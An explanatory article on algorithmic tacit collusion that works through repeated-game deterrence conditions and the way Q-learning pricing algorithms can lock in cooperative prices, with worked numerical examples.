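# When learned values deter undercutting: discounting and deviation in repeated pricing games played by Q-learners

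## Repeated pricing, discounting and Q-learning

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or even communicating. Economists explain it by repeated competition. A firm that undercuts its rivals today may face lower prices from them tomorrow, and the profit it would then lose can outweigh the immediate gain. Researchers have recently asked whether pricing software can reach the same outcome by trial and error. Most of their experiments use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price and updates it as profits come in. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let such algorithms compete in a simulated market and found that they learned to price well above the competitive level.

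Q-learning is more a research tool than a description of commercial pricing. Calvano and colleagues chose it because a few parameters with clear economic meaning describe it completely, and because more powerful game-playing programs share its architecture. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms use it widely to set prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) mentions that it also learns too slowly for live learning in a real market to be practical.

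### One period of price competition

Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. If one firm charges more than cost, the other can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so competition drives both prices down to cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) starts from this textbook case. The resulting price is a Nash price, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A cooperative price is a common price above the Nash price at which every firm earns more. A firm undercuts, or deviates, when it charges less than the cooperative price while its rivals still charge it.

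When products differ slightly, a firm keeps some of its customers even if its rival is cheaper, so both firms earn a margin at the Nash price. Calvano and colleagues simulate such a market. With a unit cost of 1, the Nash price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.93. Under their demand formula, each firm earns roughly 0.22 per period at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price earns about 0.41, and the rival earns 0.20.

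Two prices are enough to keep that ordering. Let each firm charge either a high price or a low one, with these profits per period for the firm in the left-hand column:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm prices high** | R = 10 | S = 3 |
| **Firm prices low** | T = 12 | P = 4 |

The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry uses T for the temptation to defect alone, R for the reward for joint cooperation, P for the punishment for joint defection and S for the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Here the high price is the cooperative price and the low price is the Nash price. Undercutting a rival that prices high brings a one-shot gain of T − R = 2. A firm facing a low-priced rival also does better to price low, earning 4 instead of 3. In a single period, each firm therefore prefers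 the low price whatever the other does, and each earns 4 when both could have earned 10.

### Repetition and the discount factor

When the same firms meet period after period, each firm has to weigh what it can gain now against the effect on its later profits. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, one euro of profit next period counts as δ euros today, and one euro in two periods counts as δ² euros. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate r per period, Ivaldi and colleagues give δ = 1/(1 + r). A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 percent per period, which is very high if the firms reprice every day. At 5 percent a year, the daily δ would be about 0.9999.

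The discount factor can also be read as the player's belief about the chance that the game continues for another round, as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) do in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. A firm with δ = 0.9 then expects the game to last ten periods on average. In a Q-learning program, the programmer sets δ and need not match it to an interest rate.

If a profit of x in every period for ever is worth V today, then V consists of x now plus the same stream starting one period later, so V = x + δV, which gives V = x/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, pricing high together for ever is worth 10/0.1 = 100, and pricing low together for ever is worth 40. Of the 100, 10 arrives in the current period. The other 90 is the continuation value, the discounted profit expected from the next period on.

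An undercut earns 12 now, but its continuation value depends on the rival. If the rival always priced high, whatever the firm did, the firm could undercut in every period and collect 120. If the rival responds with low prices, the first undercut is worth far less. In repeated-game theory, this gives a threshold for δ above which the threat of low prices deters the undercut. The calculation assumes that the firm knows how its rival will respond. A Q-learner starts without that knowledge and has to estimate the value of each price from the profits it receives.

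### The Q-table and its update

A Q-learner groups the situations it can face into a finite number of states. Its Q-table stores a Q-value for each price in each state. The Q-value estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the prices that look best afterwards. The greedy price in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

After each period the algorithm revises the Q-value of the price it has just charged:

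new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × (profit + δ × highest Q-value in the next state)

The bracket is a new estimate of the price's value. Its first term is the profit the firm made this period. The second approximates the continuation value by taking the highest Q-value in the state the algorithm has reached and discounting it by one period. That Q-value is itself an estimate, so each update depends partly on earlier estimates. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. At α = 0 the table never changes, and at α = 1 the new estimate completely replaces the old value. Calvano and colleagues keep α at 0.25 or below, because an algorithm with a high learning rate discards past experience too quickly while prices are still fluctuating.

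Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and both firms priced high last period. In that state, one firm's Q-values are 90 for the high price and 80 for the low price. Both firms charge the high price again, and this firm earns a profit of 10. The state is therefore unchanged and its highest Q-value is 90, so the new estimate for the high price is 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 91. The updated Q-value is (1 − 0.1) × 90 + 0.1 × 91 = 90.1.

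If both firms keep pricing high, the entry rises slowly towards 100, the true value of cooperating forever. Each update closes only a fraction α(1 − δ), or 1 percent, of the remaining gap, so the gap takes 69 periods to halve. A discount factor closer to 1 slows this further.

Meanwhile, the entry for the low price stays at 80. The algorithm revises only the entry for the price it charged and the state in which it charged it, and does not infer what another price would have earned. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, call this asynchronous updating, as opposed to synchronous methods, which revise the estimates for all prices at once. An entry can therefore stay badly wrong for as long as the firm does not charge that price.

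Every table also needs starting values. Calvano and colleagues set each price's starting value to the discounted profit it would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. In the two-price game, this makes the high price's value (10 + 3)/2 ÷ 0.1 = 65 and the low price's value (12 + 4)/2 ÷ 0.1 = 80, so a firm initially ranks the low price first. Other studies start with zeros or random numbers.

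### Memoryless and memory-one learners

The definition of a state determines how much information a learner has about its rival's response. A memoryless learner has only one state and so one Q-value per price. A memory-one learner's state consists of both firms' prices in the last period. With two firms and two possible prices, this learner has four states and eight Q-values. With the 15 prices used by Calvano and colleagues, it has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. Remembering one more period would raise the number of Q-values to about 760,000, which is one reason most studies use only one period of memory.

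The difference shows up as soon as a firm undercuts. In the earlier table, the Q-value is 90 for the high price and 80 for the low. If the firm charges the low price while its rival prices high, it earns 12. A memory-one learner then moves to a different state, "I priced low, my rival priced high". If the highest Q-value there is 70, because the rival has tended to answer undercuts with low prices, the fresh estimate is 12 + 0.9 × 70 = 75. The Q-value of the low price falls from 80 to 79.5, although the undercut earned more that period than the high price would have.

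A memoryless learner with the same two numbers has only one state, so its update after the same undercut uses its highest Q-value, 90. The update target is 12 + 0.9 × 90 = 93, which raises the Q-value of the low price from 80 to 81.3. Its table cannot record that a low price in one period led to lower profit in the next. If the rival does retaliate, the loss appears in the Q-values of whatever prices the firm charges during the retaliation.

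### Exploration

A firm that always charged its greedy price would never learn what other prices earn, so Q-learners experiment according to a rule the programmer sets in advance.

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the algorithm charges the greedy price with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it draws a price at random, with all prices equally likely. With two prices and ε = 0.1, it charges the non-greedy price 5 percent of the time, however low that price's Q-value is. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* points out that this is a drawback when some alternatives look far more promising than others. Softmax exploration (also called Boltzmann exploration) avoids this by making the probability of each price proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the price's Q-value and T is a parameter called the temperature. At a temperature of 5, Q-values of 90 for the high price and 80 for the low price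 give the low price a probability of about 12 percent. If the low price's Q-value were 50, its probability would drop to about one in 3,000. Softmax therefore makes a firm least likely to retry the prices with the lowest Q-values, including any whose Q-values are mistakenly low.

Studies also differ in how long exploration lasts. Calvano and colleagues start ε at 1 and shrink it exponentially, at a rate that in their main experiment gives each entry about 20 random visits over the whole run. They treat learning as complete once neither firm's greedy price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which typically takes from several hundred thousand to a few million periods. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, use softmax until a deadline and purely greedy prices afterward. Xu and Zhao keep ε constant, so every price is eventually tried again, and study long-run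 behavior as that constant becomes very small.

These choices affect undercutting. Once exploration has ended and both firms have settled on the high price, neither tries the low price again, so its Q-value stops changing. Under constant epsilon-greedy exploration, the firms still try the low price occasionally and update its Q-value, though the updates may be very far apart when ε is small.

### A rival that also learns

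*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that, for a single learner in a stable environment, the table of Q-values converges with probability 1 to the true values of the best available plan. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also assumes that the average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action.

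A rival satisfies that assumption if it follows a fixed rule based only on last period's prices. As Chica and colleagues note, the firm then faces an ordinary decision problem, and no plan based on a longer history can beat the best plan based on last period's prices. A rival that is itself a Q-learner breaks the assumption. If both firms priced high last period and this firm does so again, it earns 10 as long as the high price also has the higher value in the rival's table. Once the low price overtakes it there, the same price in the same state earns 3. The firm's table averages over both situations as if the rival's behavior had not changed, and as the firm adjusts, its changing prices also alter what the rival learns. Goll and colleagues describe each learner's environment as non-stationary for this reason.

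The usual simulations also depart from the theorem in other ways. Because exploration fades, a firm tries many entries only a limited number of times, and α normally stays constant. The constant α would do little harm against a fixed rival in a market without random shocks, where a given price in a given state always earns the same profit. The limited number of trials is more serious because it leaves errors in the entries the firm no longer visits. Two Q-learners usually settle down in practice, but Calvano and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees in advance that they will, or that each will have learned its best reply to the other.

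After training, one can compare the learned Q-values with the true ones, which Calvano and colleagues compute by freezing the rival's rule and solving a set of linear equations. The two can differ on the value of undercutting. The firm in the example prices high because its table has 90 for the high price and 80 for the low one, but the 80 may come from a few early undercuts, made when the rival's prices were close to random. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports trained pairs that kept prices high even though a well-chosen deviation would have been profitable. The algorithm only compares two entries in its table. When does that comparison favour the cooperative price, and when does it match what the two courses of action would actually earn?

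## The deterrence condition in repeated-game theory

In repeated-game theory, each firm has a plan that sets its price after every possible history of past prices. Each firm knows the other's plan and the profits T, R, P and S, so it can calculate what any course of action would earn without learning anything.

### The gain now against the loss later

Let W be the continuation value after a period in which both firms priced high, and W′ the continuation value after an undercut. Both count profits in next period's money, so multiplying by δ converts them into today's. Pricing high is then worth R + δW, and undercutting is worth T + δW′. The firm has no reason to undercut if

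T − R ≤ δ(W − W′)

The left side is the one-shot gain, and the right side is the discounted fall in continuation value that the undercut causes. In the two-price game with δ = 0.9, the gain is 2, and W is 100 if the firms would otherwise cooperate forever. A fall of about 2.2 in the continuation value is therefore enough to deter the undercut.

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) derives this inequality as a necessary condition for any equilibrium that keeps prices above the Nash level. If a rival ignores undercuts, W′ is at least as high as W, so any positive gain makes the undercut worthwhile. For this reason, Chica and colleagues find that "naive collusion", in which every firm charges the cooperative price whatever happened before, is not an equilibrium unless that price is a Nash price.

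### Punishment for ever

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proposed a simple plan, now called grim trigger, that makes W′ low. Firms charge the cooperative price until anyone deviates, then charge the Nash price forever. A supergame is an ordinary game that the same players repeat without end, and in the introduction Friedman recommends viewing oligopoly as one.

Under grim trigger, cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). An undercut earns T once and then P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when

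R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example, the threshold is 2/8 = 0.25. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 12 + 36 = 48. At δ = 0.25, both are worth 13.33. At δ = 0.2, undercutting is worth more, 13 compared with 12.5.

The denominator T − P is the sum of the one-shot gain, T − R, and the loss in each period of punishment, R − P. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so multiplying every profit by ten would leave it at 0.25. Raising T from 12 to 14 doubles the gain and lifts the threshold to 0.4. Raising P from 4 to 6 instead makes the punishment milder and lifts the threshold to 0.33. The profit S has no effect, because the undercutter prices low throughout the punishment and never earns S.

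### Punishment for a limited time

Firms can also punish for k periods and then return to the cooperative price. From that point on, the undercutter earns the same as if it had never deviated, so only the k periods of punishment count against the gain:

T − R ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)(R − P)

With k = 1, this becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), or 1/3 in the running example. One period of low prices therefore deters undercutting almost as well as an endless price war. When both firms follow win-stay, lose-shift, they respond to an undercut with exactly one period of low prices.

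The table gives the lowest δ that deters an undercut as the profits change, with R always at 10.

| T and P | Gain T − R | Loss R − P | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 12, P = 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| T = 12, P = 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| T = 14, P = 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| T = 16, P = 4 | 6 | 6 | none | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

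In the last row, one period of punishment takes away at most what the undercut gained, and that loss is discounted, so no δ below 1 is high enough to deter undercutting. More generally, the number of punishment periods, k, must exceed the ratio of the gain to the per-period loss. Under grim trigger, the punishment never ends, so some δ below 1 deters undercutting however large the gain.

Banerjee uses the finite form to analyse a way of protecting undercutters. A platform or a buyers' agent collects advance commitments from buyers and offers the committed demand to a seller that cuts its price far enough. While the contract lasts, the seller keeps those sales at the contract price, and its rivals can hurt it only in the rest of the market. In Banerjee's example, putting half of demand under contract raises the undercutter's profit in a punishment period from 0.20 to 0.38. If a similar contract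 raised that profit from 4 to 7 in the two-price game, the loss from punishment would halve and the one-period threshold would double to 2/3.

### When the undercutter takes the whole market

The textbook market with identical products gives the undercutter a much larger gain. Ivaldi and colleagues work out the threshold for n firms that share the market equally. Let π be the total profit at the cooperative price. Each firm earns π/n by cooperating. By charging slightly less, a firm can take practically the whole of π for one period, after which price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. With R = π/n, T = π and P = 0, the grim-trigger threshold is

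δ ≥ (π − π/n)/π = 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain the monopoly price, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. At δ = 0.6, two firms could sustain that price, while three would have to sell at cost. An extra competitor raises each firm's gain from undercutting and lowers its loss from punishment. With two firms, each gains π/2 by undercutting and loses π/2 in every period of punishment. With three, the gain is 2π/3 and the loss π/3. The ratio of the gain to the loss per period is n − 1, so a temporary price war among ten firms would have to last at least ten periods to deter undercutting, even if the firms hardly discounted the future.

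Unequal market shares also make cooperation harder. Ivaldi and colleagues find that in a duopoly, a smaller firm with market share s cooperates only if δ is at least 1 − s. A firm with 30 percent of sales would need a δ of at least 0.7. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares are rarely a cause in themselves, because shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality that affect collusion directly.

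Total profit π cancels out of the threshold, so the threshold is the same for any market size and any cooperative price up to the monopoly price. The firms can therefore sustain either all of these prices or none. Ivaldi and colleagues note that this result is specific to the simple case, and that in general more patient firms can sustain higher prices. For example, in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, with two slightly different products, grim trigger sustains the monopoly price of about 1.93 if δ is at least 0.39, but a cooperative price of 1.70 needs a δ of only about 0.17.

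### Why a single deviation is enough to check

The calculations so far compare cooperation with one particular deviation. A firm could also undercut every third period, or undercut twice and then return to the high price. There are too many such plans to check one by one, but the one-shot deviation principle makes checking them all unnecessary. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence.

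The one-shot deviation principle applies to repeated games with discounting and bounded profits. If, after every possible history, no firm can gain by charging a different price for one period and then following its plan again, given the other firms' plans, then no firm can gain from any other deviation, however long or complicated. The plans then form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each firm's plan is a best reply to the others' from every point the game could reach.

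The proof removes deviations one at a time. Suppose a complicated alternative plan gains a firm 1 unit of profit in the two-price game with δ = 0.9. Profits lie between 3 and 12, so changes after the first 50 periods affect today's value by less than half a unit. A shortened version that returns to the original plan after 50 periods therefore still gains more than half a unit. From the last period in which it deviates, the shortened version is a one-period deviation followed by a return to the original plan. By assumption such a deviation gains nothing, so the firm loses nothing by dropping it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deviation. Once all are removed, the firm is following the original plan but still earning at least half a unit more than that plan yields, which is impossible.

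Without discounting, the one-shot deviation principle can fail. For example, a player might choose a or b every day forever and win a prize only if she chooses a infinitely often. If she plans always to choose b, switching to a on a single day gains her nothing, but switching permanently would win the prize.

The words "after every possible history" are essential. Suppose that both firms plan to price high, and that if one undercuts, it must then price high forever while its rival prices low. At δ = 0.24, cooperation is worth 13.16. A firm that undercuts once and then follows the plan earns 12 in the first period and 3 in every later one, worth 12.95, so checking only the path of cooperation would reveal no profitable deviation. But after undercutting, the firm would earn 4 a period by pricing low, rather than 3 by following the plan. Undercutting and then continuing to price low is worth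 13.26, more than cooperation. The flaw in the plan appears only after an undercut, which never happens while both firms cooperate, but it makes undercutting profitable from the start.

When plans depend only on last period's prices, the histories in the two-price game reduce to four states. The memory-one version of grim trigger charges the high price only if both firms did so last period. In the state where both priced high, undercutting is not profitable if δ is at least 0.25. In the other three states, both firms are due to price low. A firm that prices high instead earns 3 rather than 4, and both firms price low next period regardless. No single deviation is profitable in any state when δ is at least 0.25, so these plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Q-tables can encode the same plan. With 15 prices, the same check covers 225 states and 14 alternative prices in each, or 3,150 comparisons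 per firm.

### Punishments that firms would carry out

Ivaldi and colleagues require that effective retaliation cost the deviating firm enough and that the other firms find it in their interest to retaliate once a deviation has occurred. Grim trigger automatically meets the second requirement, because a firm cannot do better than charge the Nash price when its rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium, which requires best replies from the start of the game, but that his strategies are also subgame perfect.

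In the two-price game, no punishment is harsher than grim trigger, because a firm can always secure 4 a period by pricing low. Adding a third price can make a harsher punishment possible. Suppose the firms can also start a price war by selling at cost. Both earn nothing during the war, but a firm that leaves while its rival stays in earns 2. A permanent war would not be credible, because each firm would rather earn 2 a period than nothing.

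The firms can solve this with a short price war. After an undercut, both sell at cost for one period and then return to the high price, but if either fails to take part, the war starts again. A firm that stays out earns 2 now but delays the return to cooperation by one period and loses 10 next period. Joining is worthwhile if 10δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.2. The original undercut also gains 2 now and loses 10 next period, so the threshold is the same. This plan therefore sustains the high price for δ between 0.2 and 0.25, where grim trigger cannot. No plan can do so below 0.2, because a firm can always secure 2 a period, and replacing P by 2 in the grim-trigger formula gives (12 − 10)/(12 − 2) = 0.2.

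Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that any path of prices that some subgame perfect equilibrium can produce is also the outcome of a simple strategy profile that is itself subgame perfect. A simple strategy profile consists of n + 1 paths of play: one that the firms intend to follow, and one punishment path for each of the n firms. Whenever a firm deviates, whether from the intended path or from a punishment, its own punishment path begins from the start. The punishment therefore need not vary with the size of the undercut or with what happened before it.

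Subgame perfection still assumes that firms will carry out a punishment that hurts them all. After an undercut, each firm earns 4 a period under grim trigger, when each could earn 10. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that players who can renegotiate may call off such a punishment. If a firm expects forgiveness, W′ rises towards W and the deterrent weakens. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain.

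### An equilibrium among many

All these thresholds depend on the game having no known last period. If both firms knew that period 100 was the last, neither would have future profit to lose in that period, so both would price low. Nothing they did in period 99 could then affect period 100, so they would price low in period 99 too, and the same argument applies back to the first period. Fudenberg and Maskin call this the classic example of how a finite horizon can shrink the set of equilibria.

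With an open-ended future, more than one outcome can be an equilibrium. If both firms always price low, a firm that switches to the high price earns 3 instead of 4 and changes nothing later, so always pricing low is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Grim trigger earns the firms far more at δ = 0.9, but both pairs of plans are subgame perfect. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, note that patient players can support permanent defection just as easily as cooperation.

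Raising δ also supports many outcomes other than cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible combination of average profits in which each earns more than the other could hold it down to. In the two-price game, that includes almost every outcome between 4 and 10 for each firm. A δ above the threshold therefore makes the high price possible without making it likely. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists can say little about whether a given industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or which one.

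The inequality also does not describe how firms would find such an equilibrium. A Q-learner may end up at the low price even when δ is far above the threshold, because the two firms never priced high together for long enough to learn how profitable that is. It may also stay at the high price even when the rival would not punish an undercut. Chica and colleagues prove that this second outcome has positive probability. Firms can settle on a high price because they never tried undercutting and so never learned that it is profitable.

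## When a learned table locks in the cooperative price

Chica and colleagues first work out what the firms' Q-tables must contain at the end of exploration for every firm to charge the cooperative price from then on. They then ask how likely learning is to produce such tables. Their firms are memory-one learners that explore by softmax until a deadline and keep updating their tables afterwards. The results cover any number of firms and any finite list of prices, though two firms and two prices are enough to show the argument.

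### Two conditions at the end of exploration

When exploration ends, two states matter. One is the current state, which depends on the last exploratory prices. The other is the state in which both firms priced high last period, because play moves there next if both firms price high now. These may be the same state.

The ranking condition requires the high price to have the highest Q-value in both of these states. The level condition applies only to the state in which both firms priced high. There, no deviation may have a Q-value above the value of cooperating forever:

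Q(deviation) ≤ R/(1 − δ)

In the running example with δ = 0.9, this ceiling is 100. A firm whose Q-values after joint high pricing are 90 for the high price and 80 for the low price is therefore below it. Every firm's table has to meet both conditions, since cooperation breaks down if even one firm has a higher Q-value for the low price.

If they all do, every firm charges the cooperative price in every later period. The tables have then reached an absorbing state, a configuration that play never leaves.

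### Why the firms never leave the high price

In the first period after the deadline, the ranking condition makes the high price greedy for both firms, so both charge it and the next state is "both priced high". If the previous state was different, the update changed only an entry for that earlier state, so the Q-values for "both priced high" are the same as at the deadline. The high price ranks first there too, so both firms charge it again.

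From now on each firm updates a single entry, the Q-value of the high price after joint high pricing. Call it u. The update is

new u = (1 − α)u + α(R + δu)

and rearranging gives

new u = [1 − α(1 − δ)] × u + α(1 − δ) × R/(1 − δ)

The two weights add up to 1, so the new value is a weighted average of the old value, u, and the value of cooperating forever, R/(1 − δ). The deviation's Q-value no longer changes, because neither firm deviates. It is below u by the ranking condition and no higher than R/(1 − δ) by the level condition, so it is also below their weighted average. The high price therefore stays greedy, both firms charge it again, and the same reasoning applies in every later period. Over time, u approaches R/(1 − δ), provided the learning rate does not shrink too quickly, and any constant α meets this requirement.

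Without the level condition, cooperation can last a long time and then break. Suppose α = 0.1 and the Q-values after joint high pricing are 110 for the high price and 105 for the low price. These values can come from generous starting values, or from exploration against a rival that rarely retaliated, since undercutting a passive rival forever is worth 120. Both firms charge the high price because it has the higher Q-value. But it earns only 10 a period, so its Q-value falls towards 100. After 69 updates it drops just below 105, and the firm undercuts even though exploration ended long before.

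Chica and colleagues extend the theorem from exploration that ends at a fixed deadline to epsilon-greedy exploration that fades fast enough for the expected number of experiments to be finite. With probability 1 there is then a last experiment, and the two conditions have the same effect from that moment on. The exponential fading that Calvano and colleagues use qualifies, but a constant exploration rate does not.

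The theorem assumes that play settles on one common price. About 60 percent of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained settled on constant prices. The rest settled into repeating cycles, which the theorem does not cover.

### The same argument at the low price

The proof does not require a high price, so firms can lock in the low price in the same way. The ceiling on deviations is then P/(1 − δ), or 40 in the example, which makes it harder for firms with optimistic tables to lock in the low price.

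The rule used by Calvano and colleagues gives starting values of 65 for the high price and 80 for the low one. If both firms keep pricing low, the Q-value of the low price falls towards 40. Once it drops below 65, the firms try the high price. At the high price, an undercutting value still at its initial 80 is well below the ceiling of 100, but the firms must first learn to rank the high price above undercutting. The 2023 paper *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also relies on optimistic starting values, as Chica and colleagues note when comparing their results with it.

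### Where a low value for undercutting comes from

Both conditions concern numbers in the firms' tables. Neither implies that undercutting would be unprofitable. The same low Q-value can reflect experience of retaliation or no experience at all:

| Source of the undercut's Q-value, at δ = 0.9 | Q-value | Within the ceiling of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm never tried it, and the table started at zero | 0 | Yes |
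| Accurate estimate when the rival follows grim trigger | 12 + 0.9 × 40 = 48 | Yes |
| Accurate estimate when the rival ignores one undercut and cooperation resumes | 12 + 0.9 × 100 = 102 | No |

In the first case the firm has learned nothing about undercutting and never will once exploration ends, whereas in the second it has learned that undercutting is unprofitable. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine when reward and punishment sustain it, and spurious when the algorithms fail to find a profitable undercut.

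If a firm undercuts many times while its rival prices high, the undercut's Q-value moves towards T plus δ times the highest Q-value in the state that follows. The level condition then becomes, approximately,

T + δ × (highest Q-value after an undercut) ≤ R/(1 − δ)

As Chica and colleagues point out, this is the incentive condition of a punishment scheme. It is the deterrence inequality from repeated-game theory, with a learned value replacing the true continuation value W′. In the example, the highest Q-value after an undercut must be at most about 97.8.

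The discount factor therefore matters far more when the firms have tried undercutting. At δ = 0.1, cooperation is worth 11.1 and undercutting a grim-trigger rival is worth 12.4. An accurate estimate of the value of undercutting would therefore violate the level condition, as expected below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.25. If a firm has never tried undercutting, its table entry for that action is still zero, which satisfies the condition at every discount factor.

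Many entries in a simulation fall between these two cases, because the firm has tried the undercut but too few times to learn its value. Suppose the rival ignores undercuts, α is 0.15, and the firm correctly values the state after an undercut at 100. Each undercut then moves its Q-value 15 percent of the way towards 102. A Q-value that starts at zero passes 100 after 25 undercuts. If the firm stops after ten, its Q-value for the undercut is about 82, although the undercut is worth 102.

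### How exploration can settle the outcome early

The tables can favour the high price so strongly that the remaining exploration cannot change the result. Each firm updates one entry per period, and no update can move an entry very far. In the running example, if all starting values lie between 0 and 120, they stay in that range. Chica and colleagues then bound the change from one update by 240α. (This is looser than necessary here, since a number between 0 and 120 moving towards another in the same range changes by at most 120α.)

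Summing that bound over the remaining exploration periods gives a learning budget B, the most any entry can change before the deadline. If the high price's Q-value leads by more than 2B, it stays ahead even if it falls by B and the rival entry rises by B. The level condition also still holds at the deadline if the deviation's Q-value plus B is at most 100. The lead has to hold in every state, because the state at the deadline depends on exploratory prices that the firms have not yet drawn.

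With α = 0.01 and ten exploration periods left, B is 24. The high price needs a lead of more than 48 in every state, and the low price's Q-value after joint high pricing must not exceed 76. With α = 0.15, one remaining period requires a lead of more than 72. Two remaining periods would require a lead of more than 144, which is impossible in a table limited to 120. More generally, the learning rates over the remaining periods must add up to less than 0.25. In a simulation with α = 0.15 and hundreds of thousands of exploratory periods, this result can guarantee the outcome only at the very end.

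If exploration is short or learning is very slow, the guarantee can hold before the firms set their first prices. With α = 0.01 and four exploration periods, B = 9.6. If both tables start with 50 for the high price and 0 for the low price in every state, these starting values ensure that the firms end up at the high price, whatever they try along the way.

A random starting table can do the same by luck. Let the programmer draw every entry independently and evenly between 0 and 90. In any one state of one firm's table, the chance that the high price leads by more than 2B is

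½ × (1 − 19.2/90)² ≈ 0.31

Two firms with four states each need eight such leads, so the probability is at least 0.31 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 12,000. With 15 prices they need 450 leads, each with a chance of at most 1 in 15, so the lower bound falls below 10⁻⁵²⁹.

These tiny numbers say little about how often lock-in happens. The bound requires a lead in all four states, while the absorption theorem needs the right ranking in only one or two. If learning during exploration is negligible and the last exploratory prices are effectively random, play is at "both priced high" a quarter of the time, and then one correct ranking per firm is enough. Otherwise each firm needs two. The probability that the conditions hold is

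¼ × ¼ + ¾ × 1/16 ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. The corresponding bound is 0.4 percent.

### Starting from a table of zeros

Chica and colleagues also give a second bound, for tables that start at zero and so favour no price. It answers the possible objection that a lucky starting table only shifts the assumption from the end of learning to the beginning. For this bound, they follow one run in which every firm happens to draw the high price in every exploration period.

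Take two firms, α = 0.15, δ = 0.9, a temperature of 10 and four exploration periods, and suppose play starts in the state where both priced low. In the first period all Q-values are zero, so each firm draws the high price with probability ½. If both do, each earns 10, but the update goes to an entry in the starting state. Both firms now face the state "both priced high", where their Q-values are still zero, and the odds are again even. The second joint high price raises the relevant entry to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. In the third period each firm therefore draws the high price with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15)), or 53.7 percent. Another profit of 10 then raises the entry to

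0.85 × 1.5 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.9 × 1.5) ≈ 2.98

and the fourth draw favours the high price with probability 57.4 percent.

The table compares this run with one in which both firms always draw the low price and earn 4. The figures for the second run apply if it starts in any state other than "both priced low".

| Exploration period | High price: Q-value | High price: chance per firm | Low price: Q-value | Low price: chance per firm |
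|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 53.7% | 0.60 | 51.5% |
| 4 | 2.98 | 57.4% | 1.19 | 53.0% |
| Both firms, all four periods | | 0.59% | | 0.47% |

The last row is the product of the four chances, squared because both firms must make the same draws. At the end of the first run, the Q-value is 4.43 for the high price and still 0 for undercutting. Both conditions hold, so the firms price high forever, an outcome with a probability of at least about 0.6 percent. The same reasoning gives a probability of at least about 0.5 percent for permanent low prices.

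In the first run, no firm has undercut or punished another. The discount factor has almost no influence on the bound for the high price. Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces that bound only from 0.595 to 0.585 percent, even though no punishment in the two-price game can deter undercutting at δ = 0.1. The temperature matters much more. Lowering it from 10 to 1 makes early profits influence later draws more strongly and raises the bounds to 3.8 percent for the high price and 1.5 percent for the low one. Faster learning and a larger cooperative profit also raise the bound for the high price.

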